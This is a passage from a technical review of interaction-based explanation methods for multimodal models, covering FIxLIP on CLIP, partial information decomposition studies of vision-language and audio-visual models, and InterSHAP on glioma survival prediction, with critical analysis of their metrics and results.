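A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. To find the terms, the method keeps each part visible with probability p, hides the rest, runs the model, and minimises the squared error of the approximation. With p = 0.5, the result is a faithful version of the Banzhaf index that Tsai and colleagues also describe. Other values of p give weighted Banzhaf interactions.

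The choice of p determines where the approximation is accurate. In the red car example, single and pairwise terms cannot reproduce a three-part effect exactly, so there must be errors somewhere. The best approximations are:

| p | Each pair | Each single part | Constant | Predicted output, all visible (true value 1) | Predicted output, none visible (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
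| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.49 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

A high p makes the explanation accurate for nearly complete inputs, which are the ones people care about. A photograph is unrecognisable when most of its patches are hidden, and a caption is ambiguous when most of its words are missing. The model's outputs on such inputs reveal little about its normal behaviour, but the Shapley index gives half its weight to contexts in which fewer than half of the other parts are visible.

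FIxLIP also uses CLIP's separate branches for images and text. It encodes the masked images and masked texts separately, then compares every image with every text. With a thousand of each, it gets a million similarities from only 2,000 encodings. Because these combinations reuse the same masks, they are less informative than a million independent ones. Reusing the encodings made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. This would not work for ViLT, which processes the patches and words together.

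The number of pairs is still a problem. In a CLIP model, an image with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, so for larger models Baniecki and colleagues keep only the 72 patches and tokens that seem most important, or only the pairs that join a patch to a word. Their experiments took about 16 days on a cluster with 16 A100 processors. MultiSHAP is also slow, taking 70 seconds per example on a laptop, or almost ten hours for 500 examples.

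The explanations can reveal surprising matches, as in one example where the strongest interaction was between the token "doll" and a patch of the photograph containing the written word "dollar". The choice of parts matters because a tokenizer may split one word into several tokens. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to an encoder for medical images and text, where long technical terms make such splits likely.

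### The pointing game

To check whether FIxLIP matches words to the right parts of an image, Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image. The text named one to four of the objects. Each word should have a positive interaction with its own photograph and negative interactions with the others. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the right sign.

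The table shows results for FIxLIP and three other methods on a small CLIP model. GAME and Grad-ECLIP give each patch a single importance value, while exCLIP scores pairs of patches and words.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
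| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The team concludes that methods without pair scores fail this test, but they could hardly pass it. If a patch has one positive value for every word, that value is right for one word and wrong for the others. The best possible score is then 1/2 with two objects, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four, and GAME and Grad-ECLIP come close to these limits with three and four objects. The stated random baseline of 0.25 also suits only methods with positive values. Pairs with random signs would score 0.5, so FIxLIP's 0.8 is good but less impressive than the 0.25 baseline suggests.

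The pointing game also does not consistently favour weighted Banzhaf interactions over Shapley ones. The two score almost equally on the small model. On a larger CLIP model, weighted Banzhaf interactions scored 0.80 to 0.81 with p = 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.78 with p = 0.7, while Shapley interactions scored 0.76 to 0.79.

### Insertion and deletion

The second test measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of hiding parts. For each number k, it finds the k parts that, according to the explanation, should give the highest similarity and the k that should give the lowest, then runs the model on both sets. Plotting the results for every k gives two curves, and a larger area between them means a better explanation. A random explanation scores 0.

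On 1,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO, FIxLIP had a larger area than GAME, Grad-ECLIP and exCLIP. As expected, p = 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was hidden, and p = 0.3 worked better when more was hidden. The photographs had the highest CLIP similarities to their captions in the dataset, so the result may not extend to poorly matched captions.

exCLIP did badly here despite having the best scores in the pointing game with two or more objects. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves out the single terms and the pairs within one modality. A method can therefore identify the right pairs of patches and words without predicting the model's output, so neither test can replace the other.

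A third test compares the predicted and actual similarities for random sets of visible parts. The competing methods had rank correlations of about 0.5, and FIxLIP did better, particularly when the test and the fitting hid parts at the same rate. That is almost guaranteed, because FIxLIP minimises its error on such sets. Explanations fitted with p = 0.7 also worked much better on p = 0.3 masks than those fitted with p = 0.3 did on p = 0.7 masks, which is a more informative result.

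Insertion, deletion and random masking all test an explanation on masked inputs, usually with the same kind of masking that produced it. They can show that the explanation describes the model's behaviour on such inputs, but not that the model treats a photograph with some patches set to zero as it would treat a real photograph without the objects in those patches.

### Separate experts for synergy and redundancy

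*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the distinction into the model. Its FL-I²MoE is a mixture of experts, meaning several small networks whose predictions the model combines with learned weights. Each modality has an expert for its unique evidence, and two more experts handle synergistic and redundant evidence respectively. An additional training loss, taken from the earlier I²MoE model, encourages the experts to specialise. Fixed pretrained encoders supply a vector for every patch and token.

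To explain a prediction, the team first uses attention and gradients to find the most important parts for each expert. Pairs in the synergy expert then get an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, based on only four random contexts. For pairs in the redundancy expert, the team uses a new score. Let gᵤ, gᵥ and gᵤᵥ be the increases in output from revealing part u, part v or both, and let g_max be the larger of gᵤ and gᵥ. Then

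redundancy score = mean of max(0, min(gᵤᵥ, g_max)) / (1 + mean of |gᵤᵥ − g_max|)

where both means are over contexts. The aim is a high score when either part alone would nearly be enough. Here are four simple cases with one context each:

| Case | gᵤ | gᵥ | gᵤᵥ | Second difference | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The parts add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
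| Only both together help | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Second part is useless | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, an important word paired with an irrelevant patch gets the same score as two perfect substitutes, because the formula uses only the stronger part. Using the smaller of gᵤ and gᵥ in the numerator would fix this flaw by giving that row a score of 0.

Kim and colleagues tested the scores by masking pairs and measuring the loss of performance. They took the most important 10% of parts in each modality, formed every cross-modal pair, and masked 5% of those pairs, chosen either at random or by score. They used three datasets. MM-IMDb combines film posters with plot summaries, ENRICO combines app screenshots with simplified layouts, and MMHS150K contains hateful and non-hateful tweets with images. They measured performance by F1 on MM-IMDb and by accuracy on the other two.

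| Dataset | No masking | Synergy: random pairs | Synergy: top pairs | Redundancy: random pairs | Redundancy: top pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| ENRICO | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| MMHS150K | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 |

They report that masking the top pairs consistently does more damage, but on MMHS150K masking the top synergy pairs did no more damage than masking random ones. Most of the other differences are small, and all come from a single trained model per dataset. If the ENRICO test set had 292 screens, which fits the reported accuracies, the additional errors were on ten screens for synergy and two for redundancy.

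Masking a pair also removes whatever each part contributes alone, so even an additive model would lose accuracy. Isolating the interaction would require masking each part separately as well and calculating a second difference. Choosing all the pairs from the most important 10% only reduces this problem, because importance still varies within that group.

FL-I²MoE scored higher than the original I²MoE, with an F1 of 67.9 versus 60.3 on MM-IMDb and an accuracy of 51.3% versus 45.4% on ENRICO. These gains may have little to do with the use of individual patches and tokens, since a better encoder alone can produce such gains. The paper describes the two models' encoders as identical in one place and different in another.

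### A test with known answers

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, generated grids of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?", so they knew which objects determined the answer and didn't have to rely on masking to judge an explanation. They trained two models of the same kind. One learned from grids with blue pentagons on both sides of the circle, so it had to use the positions. The other learned from grids where every blue pentagon was on the correct side, so it could just count them. The second model was right every time on its own kind of grid but only 49% of the time on the first kind.

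A good explanation should differ between the two models. The team measured the share of each explanation's total weight that fell on the relevant objects. MultiSHAP's share was 61.6% for the model that used positions and 68.9% for the one that only counted. *MultiViz*, the gradient method described earlier, gave about 44% for both. The team concludes that MultiSHAP is biased towards models with shortcuts.

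That conclusion is too strong, because each model was tested on a different kind of grid. The counting model's grids had no blue pentagons on the wrong side that could receive weight, so its share would probably have been higher even if the models had worked the same way.

The team also found that MultiSHAP highlights pentagons on the wrong side of the circle, which cannot affect the answer. This may still be correct, because MultiSHAP averages over contexts with some words hidden, and when "left of the red circle" is hidden, every blue pentagon counts. With uniform sampling, all five of those words are visible in only one context in 32. A perfect model could therefore have large interactions between the word "pentagons" and pentagons that are irrelevant to the full question. A high p, as in FIxLIP, would reduce this effect.

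### Adding up the pairs

Adding up the interactions between patches and words gives one score for the whole model, but that score depends on the index and on the size of the patches. Suppose a model outputs 1 when one word and a certain number of patches are all visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding the whole image or the whole text gives a second difference of 1 however many patches there are. The table shows the sum of the interactions between the word and the patches.

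| Index | 1 patch | 2 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |

The Banzhaf total is almost zero with ten patches because the other nine are rarely all visible at once. Shapley-Taylor assigns most of the effect to pairs of patches, which don't count as interaction between modalities. The Shapley interaction index gives a total of 1.33 with two words and two patches, although it looks ideal in this example.

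Interactions with opposite signs can cancel out. If a word makes one patch raise the output by 1 and another lower it by 1, the second difference for the whole image and text is 0, while the absolute interactions add up to 2. The first number measures the net effect, and the second measures the total strength of the interactions. Totals also can't be compared between models that divide images differently, such as the CLIP models with 49 and 196 patches. A car that covers two patches in the first would cover about eight in the second, so the total could change even if both models used the car in the same way.

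## Vision-language and audio-visual models measured with PID

Most models in the earlier PID experiments were small networks trained for one task. Large vision-language models are harder to measure because they answer in words and have no separate classifier for each modality. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, addressed this by using multiple-choice questions, whose answers are single letters. They measured 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (whether an object is in the picture), Reefknot (how objects relate to each other) and PMC-VQA (medical images).

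### From three predictions to a PID

The target is the model's own prediction, so the correct answers play no part. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and read off the probability of each answer option.
2. Replace the image's embeddings with random noise that has the same mean and spread, and run the model again. This gives the text-only prediction.
3. Do the same to the text, which gives the image-only prediction.
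4. If the options together receive a score below 0.3, replace the prediction with equal probabilities. Otherwise, rescale it to add up to 1.
5. Average the image embeddings into one vector and the text embeddings into another. Pass both vectors and the three predictions to BATCH, the neural estimator described earlier.

Without the fourth step, a model that gives 2% to "A", 1% to "B" and the rest to other words would appear 67% confident in "A".

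The method needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's embeddings. It therefore excludes free-form answers and closed models.

### Synergy as what the image adds

The third step replaces the answer options along with the question, so a model given only the image has no information about what is being asked or what A, B, C and D stand for, and no basis for choosing a letter. In a Reefknot example in the paper, the image-only prediction is 25% for every option in all four models shown.

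If the image alone provides no information, R and U₁ must both be zero, because they add up to I(X₁; Y). The other two parts then follow without any search for a minimum:

U₂ = I(X₂; Y)

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

Synergy is then the information gained by adding the image. Any question about a picture will produce synergy if the model uses the picture, however easy the question is.

The results largely fit this. Xiu and colleagues found that R and U₁ were small almost everywhere, with POPE the main exception. They also tried three ways of summarising the embeddings, and the synergy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench was 1.112 bits each time, which they take as a sign of robustness. But if the image-only prediction is uninformative, the summary vectors cannot affect the result, so the test reveals little about how well BATCH works. The estimates for single questions look rougher. In the Reefknot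 example, Gemma3-4B's estimated vision uniqueness is 0.57 bits, despite its 25% image-only predictions.

For example, a model could show 1.1 bits of synergy on questions with four options if it uses each letter equally often overall. Suppose that without the image it gives 70% to one letter and 10% to each of the others, which carries 0.64 bits. With the image, it gives 97% to one letter and 1% to each of the others, which carries 1.76 bits. Synergy is the difference, 1.12 bits.

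The calculation does not depend on whether the two predictions favour the same letter. If the model were already 97% sure without the image, synergy would be zero even if the image changed its answer every time. Something similar happened with a map question about Massachusetts. A Gemma3 model strongly favoured Vermont from the text alone and answered correctly with the map, but its synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues describe this as visual evidence overriding a language bias without fusion.

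It is a clear interaction by the functional definition. Suppose the probability of "Massachusetts" is about 1 with both inputs, 0 with the text alone, and 0.25 with the image alone or with neither. The second difference is then 1 − 0.25 − 0 + 0.25 = 1.

The mistake comes from treating a masked model's answer as information about the normal model's answer. PID requires the average of the normal answers over the images that could accompany a question:

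p(y | x₂) = Σ p(x₁ | x₂) p(y | x₁, x₂)

When a model receives noise instead of an image, its output may be quite different from this average. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their single-modality predictions are approximate.

### Accuracy and image removal

The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models. The first four columns compare PID values with accuracy, and the last compares synergy with the drop in accuracy when the image is removed.

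| Benchmark | S | U₂ (language) | Total information | R − S | S and accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.632 | −0.757 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.157 | −0.701 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.266 | −0.348 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.559 | −0.587 | 0.400 |

The team calls MMBench and POPE synergy-driven, and more accurate models have more synergy on both. It calls Reefknot and PMC-VQA knowledge-driven, because language uniqueness has a larger share there and is more closely related to accuracy than on the first two. But even on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, synergy correlates with accuracy slightly more than language uniqueness does, though the synergy correlation on Reefknot could be due to chance (p = 0.073).

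PID also adds little to these correlations. The simpler quantity R − S, which needs only ordinary mutual information, does about as well as synergy on three benchmarks and better on PMC-VQA.

Some of the correlation with accuracy may come from whether models follow instructions. An answer counts as correct only if its first word is the right letter, so a model that replies in full sentences can score 0%. Such a model probably also gives the letters little probability. If so, the fourth step replaces its predictions with equal probabilities, which makes its synergy zero. Older models such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu often ignored the required format.

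Synergy and the accuracy lost when the image is removed both compare the model's answers with and without the image, so their correlation is a limited test of whether synergy predicts behaviour. Synergy measures how much more certain the model becomes when the image is added, and the accuracy loss measures how many more answers it gets right. A model can become more certain without becoming more accurate, so the correlation is some evidence that the added certainty is useful. It is not independent evidence of interaction, because an additive model that used the image would also lose accuracy without it.

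### A second study of 20 models

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 20 models from seven families. It used the same four benchmarks and added MMMU and MMStar, whose designers tried to exclude questions that models can answer without the image.

The main correlations held in these models, which did not include InstructBLIP or Fuyu, so those two models' formatting problems cannot fully explain the correlations. On MMBench, MMStar and POPE, synergy had a correlation of about 0.7 or more with accuracy and about 0.8 or more with the accuracy lost without the image. Total information was moderately correlated with accuracy (0.42 to 0.59) but hardly at all with the accuracy lost (an absolute correlation of at most 0.12). Synergy therefore indicates something about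 reliance on the image that total information does not.

On the other three benchmarks, synergy was only weakly related to either. One reason is that removing the image lowered no model's score there by more than 3.8 percentage points, which leaves little variation to explain.

Here are six of the models. The PID values are in bits, and the accuracies are percentages with and without the image.

| Model | MMBench: S | U (text) | Accuracy | PMC-VQA: S | U (text) | Accuracy |
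|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.10 | 0.63 | 85.4 / 74.2 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 53.1 / 50.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.88 | 0.42 | 88.0 / 76.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 52.0 / 50.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 1.47 | 0.29 | 91.3 / 78.5 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 56.8 / 54.5 |
| Cambrian-8B | 0.05 | 1.47 | 71.6 / 68.2 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 39.6 / 39.0 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 79.6 / 74.5 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 46.4 / 45.6 |
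| Gemma3-27B | 0.15 | 1.78 | 84.1 / 83.2 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 53.4 / 53.2 |

Both studies conclude that the differences between model families are stable. Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision models have relatively high synergy, while Gemma3 and Cambrian models rely more on text. The contrast is clearest for Gemma3 on MMBench, where all three sizes have less than 0.2 bits of synergy and lose at most 1.5 points without the image. It is less stable for Cambrian, whose synergy on MMBench rises from 0.05 to 0.62 bits between its two sizes, and on POPE, where Gemma3-12B has 0.53 bits of synergy, close to the 0.57 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

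This contrast between families accounts for only part of the correlation between synergy and the accuracy lost when the image is removed. On MMBench, the published values give a rank correlation of 0.86 for all 20 models and 0.70 for the 15 that remain without Gemma3 and Cambrian. Among models that all use the image, synergy therefore seems to track roughly how much each one relies on it.

The term "knowledge-driven" is harder to defend, because language uniqueness here measures how confident the model is, whether or not it knows the answer. Gemma3-27B has 2.00 bits of language uniqueness on PMC-VQA, the maximum for four options, which implies that it is certain of every answer from the text alone. Yet without the image it is right only 53.2% of the time.

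### Totals that are too high

A more basic problem with the POPE results is that the four parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B, even though a yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of information.

POPE is also the only benchmark with much redundancy, between 0.18 and 0.42 bits in Fang and colleagues' results. Xiu and colleagues suggest that seeing an object and understanding its name can each confirm that it is present. This can't be right, because answering requires both the question, which names the object, and the picture, which shows whether it is there.

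The way the method calculates information offers a more likely explanation. Fang and colleagues score each image-only prediction as

Σ p(y | x₁) log₂ [ p(y | x₁) / p̂(y) ]

where p̂(y) is the average prediction with both inputs. Suppose a model says "yes" to half the questions normally, but is always 90% sure of "yes" when noise replaces the question. Its image-only answer never depends on the image, so the image alone provides no information. The formula nevertheless gives 0.53 bits, because 90% differs from the average of 50%. If the text-only prediction has a similar bias, the two look redundant.

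The text-only accuracies on POPE are also surprisingly high, at 73% to 84%. It is unclear how a model could answer questions like "Is there a dog in the picture?" so well without a picture.

The two studies' estimates differ by at most 0.015 bits for the four models whose values Xiu and colleagues list to three decimals. The procedure is clearly repeatable, but a second study that uses the same masking and estimator will repeat most of the first study's errors.

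### Video, audio and a fixed question

Fang and colleagues' main subject is models that take video and audio as well as text. They argue that text has a different role from the other two, because it specifies the task. Their Sensory PID keeps the question fixed and divides the information that video V and audio A add to it:

I(Y; V, A | T) = R + U(video) + U(audio) + S

To estimate it, they run the model on the question with both audio and video, with noise in place of the audio, and with noise in place of the video. They also replace the abrupt confidence threshold with a gradual one. For example, if the options receive half the required probability, the prediction is an equal mix of the model's rescaled answer and a uniform distribution over the options.

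They tested three models on MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about videos of musical performances, with 1,800 questions in each of three groups. Audio questions depend mainly on the sound, visual questions depend mainly on the picture, and fusion questions, such as "Is the violin playing the higher pitch?", are meant to require both. The table omits redundancy because it was at most 0.005 bits throughout.

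| Questions | Model | U (video) | U (audio) | S | Total | Accuracy | Without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | VITA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 51.6 | 25.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 48.0 | 22.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| Visual | VITA-1.5 7B | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.75 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
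| | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.81 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| Fusion | VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2.17 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 2.01 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 2.39 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

They call the low synergy on fusion questions a "sensory synergy bottleneck". Measured in bits, each model has the most synergy on the fusion questions, as it should. But synergy makes up only 10% to 13% of the total there, less than the 12% to 16% on audio questions.

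The accuracies support the broad conclusion without any PID. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 13 to 26 points on audio questions, so the models can use sound, but by only 1.6 to 4 points on fusion questions. The reason for the smaller drop is less clear. The example question has a yes-or-no answer, and if most fusion questions do, an accuracy of 52% to 62% is not much better than guessing. Synergy would then be low because the models can't do the task, rather than because they do it from the picture alone.

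The exact PID values are unreliable. The prompts offer either two or four options, so no total can exceed 2 bits, but all three fusion totals do. If BATCH set the minimum total information too high and the calculation then reset negative redundancy to zero, this would produce high uniqueness, almost no redundancy, too little synergy and an impossible total. The table shows this pattern, although other errors could also produce it.

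There is a further problem with the conditioning. To find what video and audio add to the question, one has to subtract what the question reveals by itself:

I(Y; V, A | T) = I(Y; V, A, T) − I(Y; T)

The procedure compares every prediction with the average answer over all questions and never runs the model on the question alone, so the total still includes any information from the question's wording.

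Fang and colleagues also paired questions with the wrong video or the wrong audio. The wrong video lowered accuracy much more than the wrong audio did, even on fusion questions, which is consistent with video's larger uniqueness. They plot the results but don't give figures for how much accuracy fell.

In another test, they kept the video and audio but changed the question from whether the violin was playing the high pitch to "Which instrument is being played?" Synergy in the later layers fell substantially, while the earlier information from each modality changed little. This makes sense because the second question needs less comparison of sight and sound. However, they present the result as an illustration, not an average over many questions, and the new question also changes the possible answers.

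### Where synergy appears in the network

Xiu and colleagues followed information through the layers using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer as if the network ended there. They describe three phases. The early layers contain almost no information about the answer. Language uniqueness then rises and peaks just before the last layer, and some synergy appears in the middle-to-late layers. At the last layer, language uniqueness drops and synergy rises sharply.

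The evidence for this pattern is more limited than the description suggests. Of the six models examined, only Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 showed it in full. The logit lens gave no meaningful predictions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and InternVL3-2B lacked the final drop in language uniqueness. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern on two more benchmarks, but again in LLaVA-1.5. In their audio-visual models, unique video information appeared first, followed by audio and synergy.

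The network may also have combined the image and the text much earlier than the jump at the last layer suggests. Intermediate layers were not trained to work with the output step, so a prediction may become readable only at the end.

*How Vision Becomes Language* reports almost the opposite result for LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. For six types of GQA question, information unique to the image was highest in the first layers and then declined. Information unique to language rose sharply from about layer 19 of 32 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the LLaVA-1.5 results range from 2.5% to 11%, depending on the question type.

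Most of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of the two sources. Xiu and colleagues use the original inputs and remove one to see what the other provides. *How Vision Becomes Language* uses the contents of the image positions and the question positions at each layer. As in the earlier XOR example, information synergistic between the inputs counts as unique to language once only the question positions contain the answer. Vision uniqueness also has a different meaning inside the network, where *GeoPID* (2026) amplifies it to counter over-reliance on text.

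Both accounts could therefore describe one process, in which visual information moves into the question positions and the model finishes its answer there. The team tested this by blocking attention from the question to the image in all layers of LLaVA-1.6. For questions about spatial relations, image uniqueness rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits and synergy from 0.85 to 1.07, as they had predicted. But synergy fell on three of the six question types. More importantly, if language uniqueness at the end consists largely of visual information, blocking that information should greatly reduce language uniqueness, but it rose by 4% to 10% on three types and fell by at most 3.3% on the other three.

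The numbers are also hard to interpret. The totals range from 14 to 32 bits, but the answers to 900 questions would have an entropy of only 9.8 bits even if they were all different. The paper describes the target as a task label in one place and as the score of the correct answer in another. It also uses the MMI measure of redundancy, which would force one of the two uniqueness values to be exactly zero, but five of the six question types have positive values for both. The team warns against trusting the absolute values, and the shares seem doubtful for the same reasons.

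### When synergy appears in training

Xiu and colleagues also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5, which has two stages. The first stage trains only the projector, a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the projector and the language model together on questions and instructions about images. Xiu and colleagues saved four versions of the model from each stage and measured them on MMBench and PMC-VQA.

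Synergy and language uniqueness stayed low throughout the first stage and rose during the second. Synergy rose more than language uniqueness in the 7-billion-parameter model, but less in the 13-billion-parameter model. The team concludes that the models learn fusion mainly during instruction tuning.

This is plausible, but the low language uniqueness in the first stage suggests another explanation. The language model does not change during that stage, and it should already be able to answer some questions from the text. If its estimated information is still close to zero, the model may not be answering with a letter, and the confidence threshold would then erase both synergy and language uniqueness. The team checked that the threshold made little difference for four finished models, but not for these early versions. Measuring how much probability the early versions give to the answer letters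 would help distinguish learning to combine the inputs from learning the answer format.

### Diagnosing single questions

PID can also describe what a benchmark question requires, rather than what a model does. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into four types: redundant, visual-dominant, textual-dominant and synergistic. Its method, SRCoD, starts with LSMI's estimates for each question, with the correct answer as the target. It then adjusts them to fit the responses of 14 models under four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither.

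The answer options are visible in every condition, which changes the meaning of the types. For a question about a man's shoes, the options list kinds of footwear, so someone who sees only the picture can guess the question and choose "black leather boots". Zhang and colleagues therefore count the question as visual-dominant. Xiu and colleagues hide the options along with the question, so the same information would count as synergy under their masking.

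The method was tested against human answers to 1,000 questions each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. Only questions that most people could answer with everything visible were kept. Five people then answered each question from the image and options, and five from the question and options. If a majority answered correctly in only one condition, the modality shown in that condition was dominant. The question was redundant if majorities answered correctly in both conditions, and synergistic if they did so in neither.

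| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| LSMI alone | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Model responses alone (M3IRT) | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

LSMI alone agreed with people only slightly more often than chance on MMMU. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.205 over the three benchmarks, below the 0.239 for random choice. Mixing its estimates with M3IRT's in fixed proportions gave worse agreement than M3IRT alone, and the agreement fell further as LSMI's weight increased. LSMI's estimates helped only when SRCoD could learn how to use them and override them.

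The human labels are imperfect too, because some people guess correctly. With two options, five people who all guess have a 50% chance of a correct majority. A two-option question that requires both inputs would then have only a 25% chance of being labelled synergistic, compared with 80% for a four-option question. At least some ScienceQA questions have only two options.

SRCoD's classification carries over to model families that were not used to fit it. On questions that SRCoD classed as synergistic, Qwen and Ministral models were 11 to 23 percentage points more accurate with both inputs than with the better single input. But such a gain does not prove functional interaction. If accuracy is 25% with neither input, 50% with either one alone and 75% with both, the gain is 25 points but the second difference is zero.

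These labels also help in interpreting the low synergy that Fang and colleagues found on MMMU, where removing the images lowered no model's score by more than 2.3 points. Some MMMU questions clearly require both the image and the text, such as one that asks which numbered point on a graph of a nerve impulse marks the resting potential. On such questions, low synergy in a model's predictions means that the model is not using the image.

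## Do better models, or models trained for synergy, show more interaction?

More accurate vision-language models tended to have more synergy. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly report the opposite in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*. They trained four networks to predict the survival of brain-tumour patients, and the least accurate one had the highest InterSHAP score.

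### Four models of glioma survival

The data came from 575 patients with glioma, 195 of whom died during follow-up. One encoder turned each patient's tissue images into 2,048 numbers, and another did the same for the activity of 12,778 genes. The four networks differ in how they combine the two lists. Early fusion joins them and passes the result through ordinary layers. Cross-attention lets the features of each modality determine what the network takes from the other. Bilinear fusion multiplies tissue features by gene features. Gated fusion averages the two lists with weights that depend on both.

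The concordance index is the proportion of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of survival, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last three columns are percentages of the model's output.

| Design | Concordance | Tissue | Genes | Interaction (InterSHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 4.82 |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 3.03 |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 36.8 | 59.5 | 3.72 |
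| Gated | 0.807 | 43.7 | 51.8 | 4.45 |

The team calls this an inverse relationship between performance and interaction, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but four designs are too few to establish one. If the order were random, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur a third of the time. The pattern also depends on early fusion, since the other three designs have almost the same concordance. In a separate cross-validation, early fusion had an InterSHAP score of only 1.05%. The team does not explain the difference, and using that figure instead would change the correlation to +0.4.

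It is much clearer that interaction was small in all four networks. Concordance was 0.18 higher in the best network than in the worst, but the shares hardly differed. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better use of each modality, as in the EMAP results on Twitter sentiment. But even a small interaction could change the order of patients with similar risks, so a direct test would be to apply EMAP to the predictions and recalculate the concordance.

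Swift and colleagues consider three explanations. Attention may help the model use each modality's signal better, it may filter out false interactions, or tissue structure and gene activity may provide independent information about survival. They favour the first, partly because bilinear fusion always multiplies the modalities but still shows little interaction.

But multiplying two features can give an almost additive result. Suppose a tissue feature and a gene feature both average 10, and both are 11 for a particular patient. Their product is 100 with both at their averages, 110 with one at the patient's value and 121 with both. Each main effect is 10 and the second difference is 1, so the original InterSHAP formula gives 1/21, or 4.8%. A bilinear network can therefore learn to suppress interaction by keeping its features far from zero relative to how much they vary.

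Another limitation is that the encoders were trained separately. The team suggests that they may remove interactions before fusion. For example, each encoder may discard details that matter only in combination with another modality, as in the earlier XOR case. Averaging the features over all patches of a tissue slide may have the same effect. For future work, the team proposes training the encoders together with the fusion network, which would show whether either step removes useful interactions.

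### Log-risk and masking

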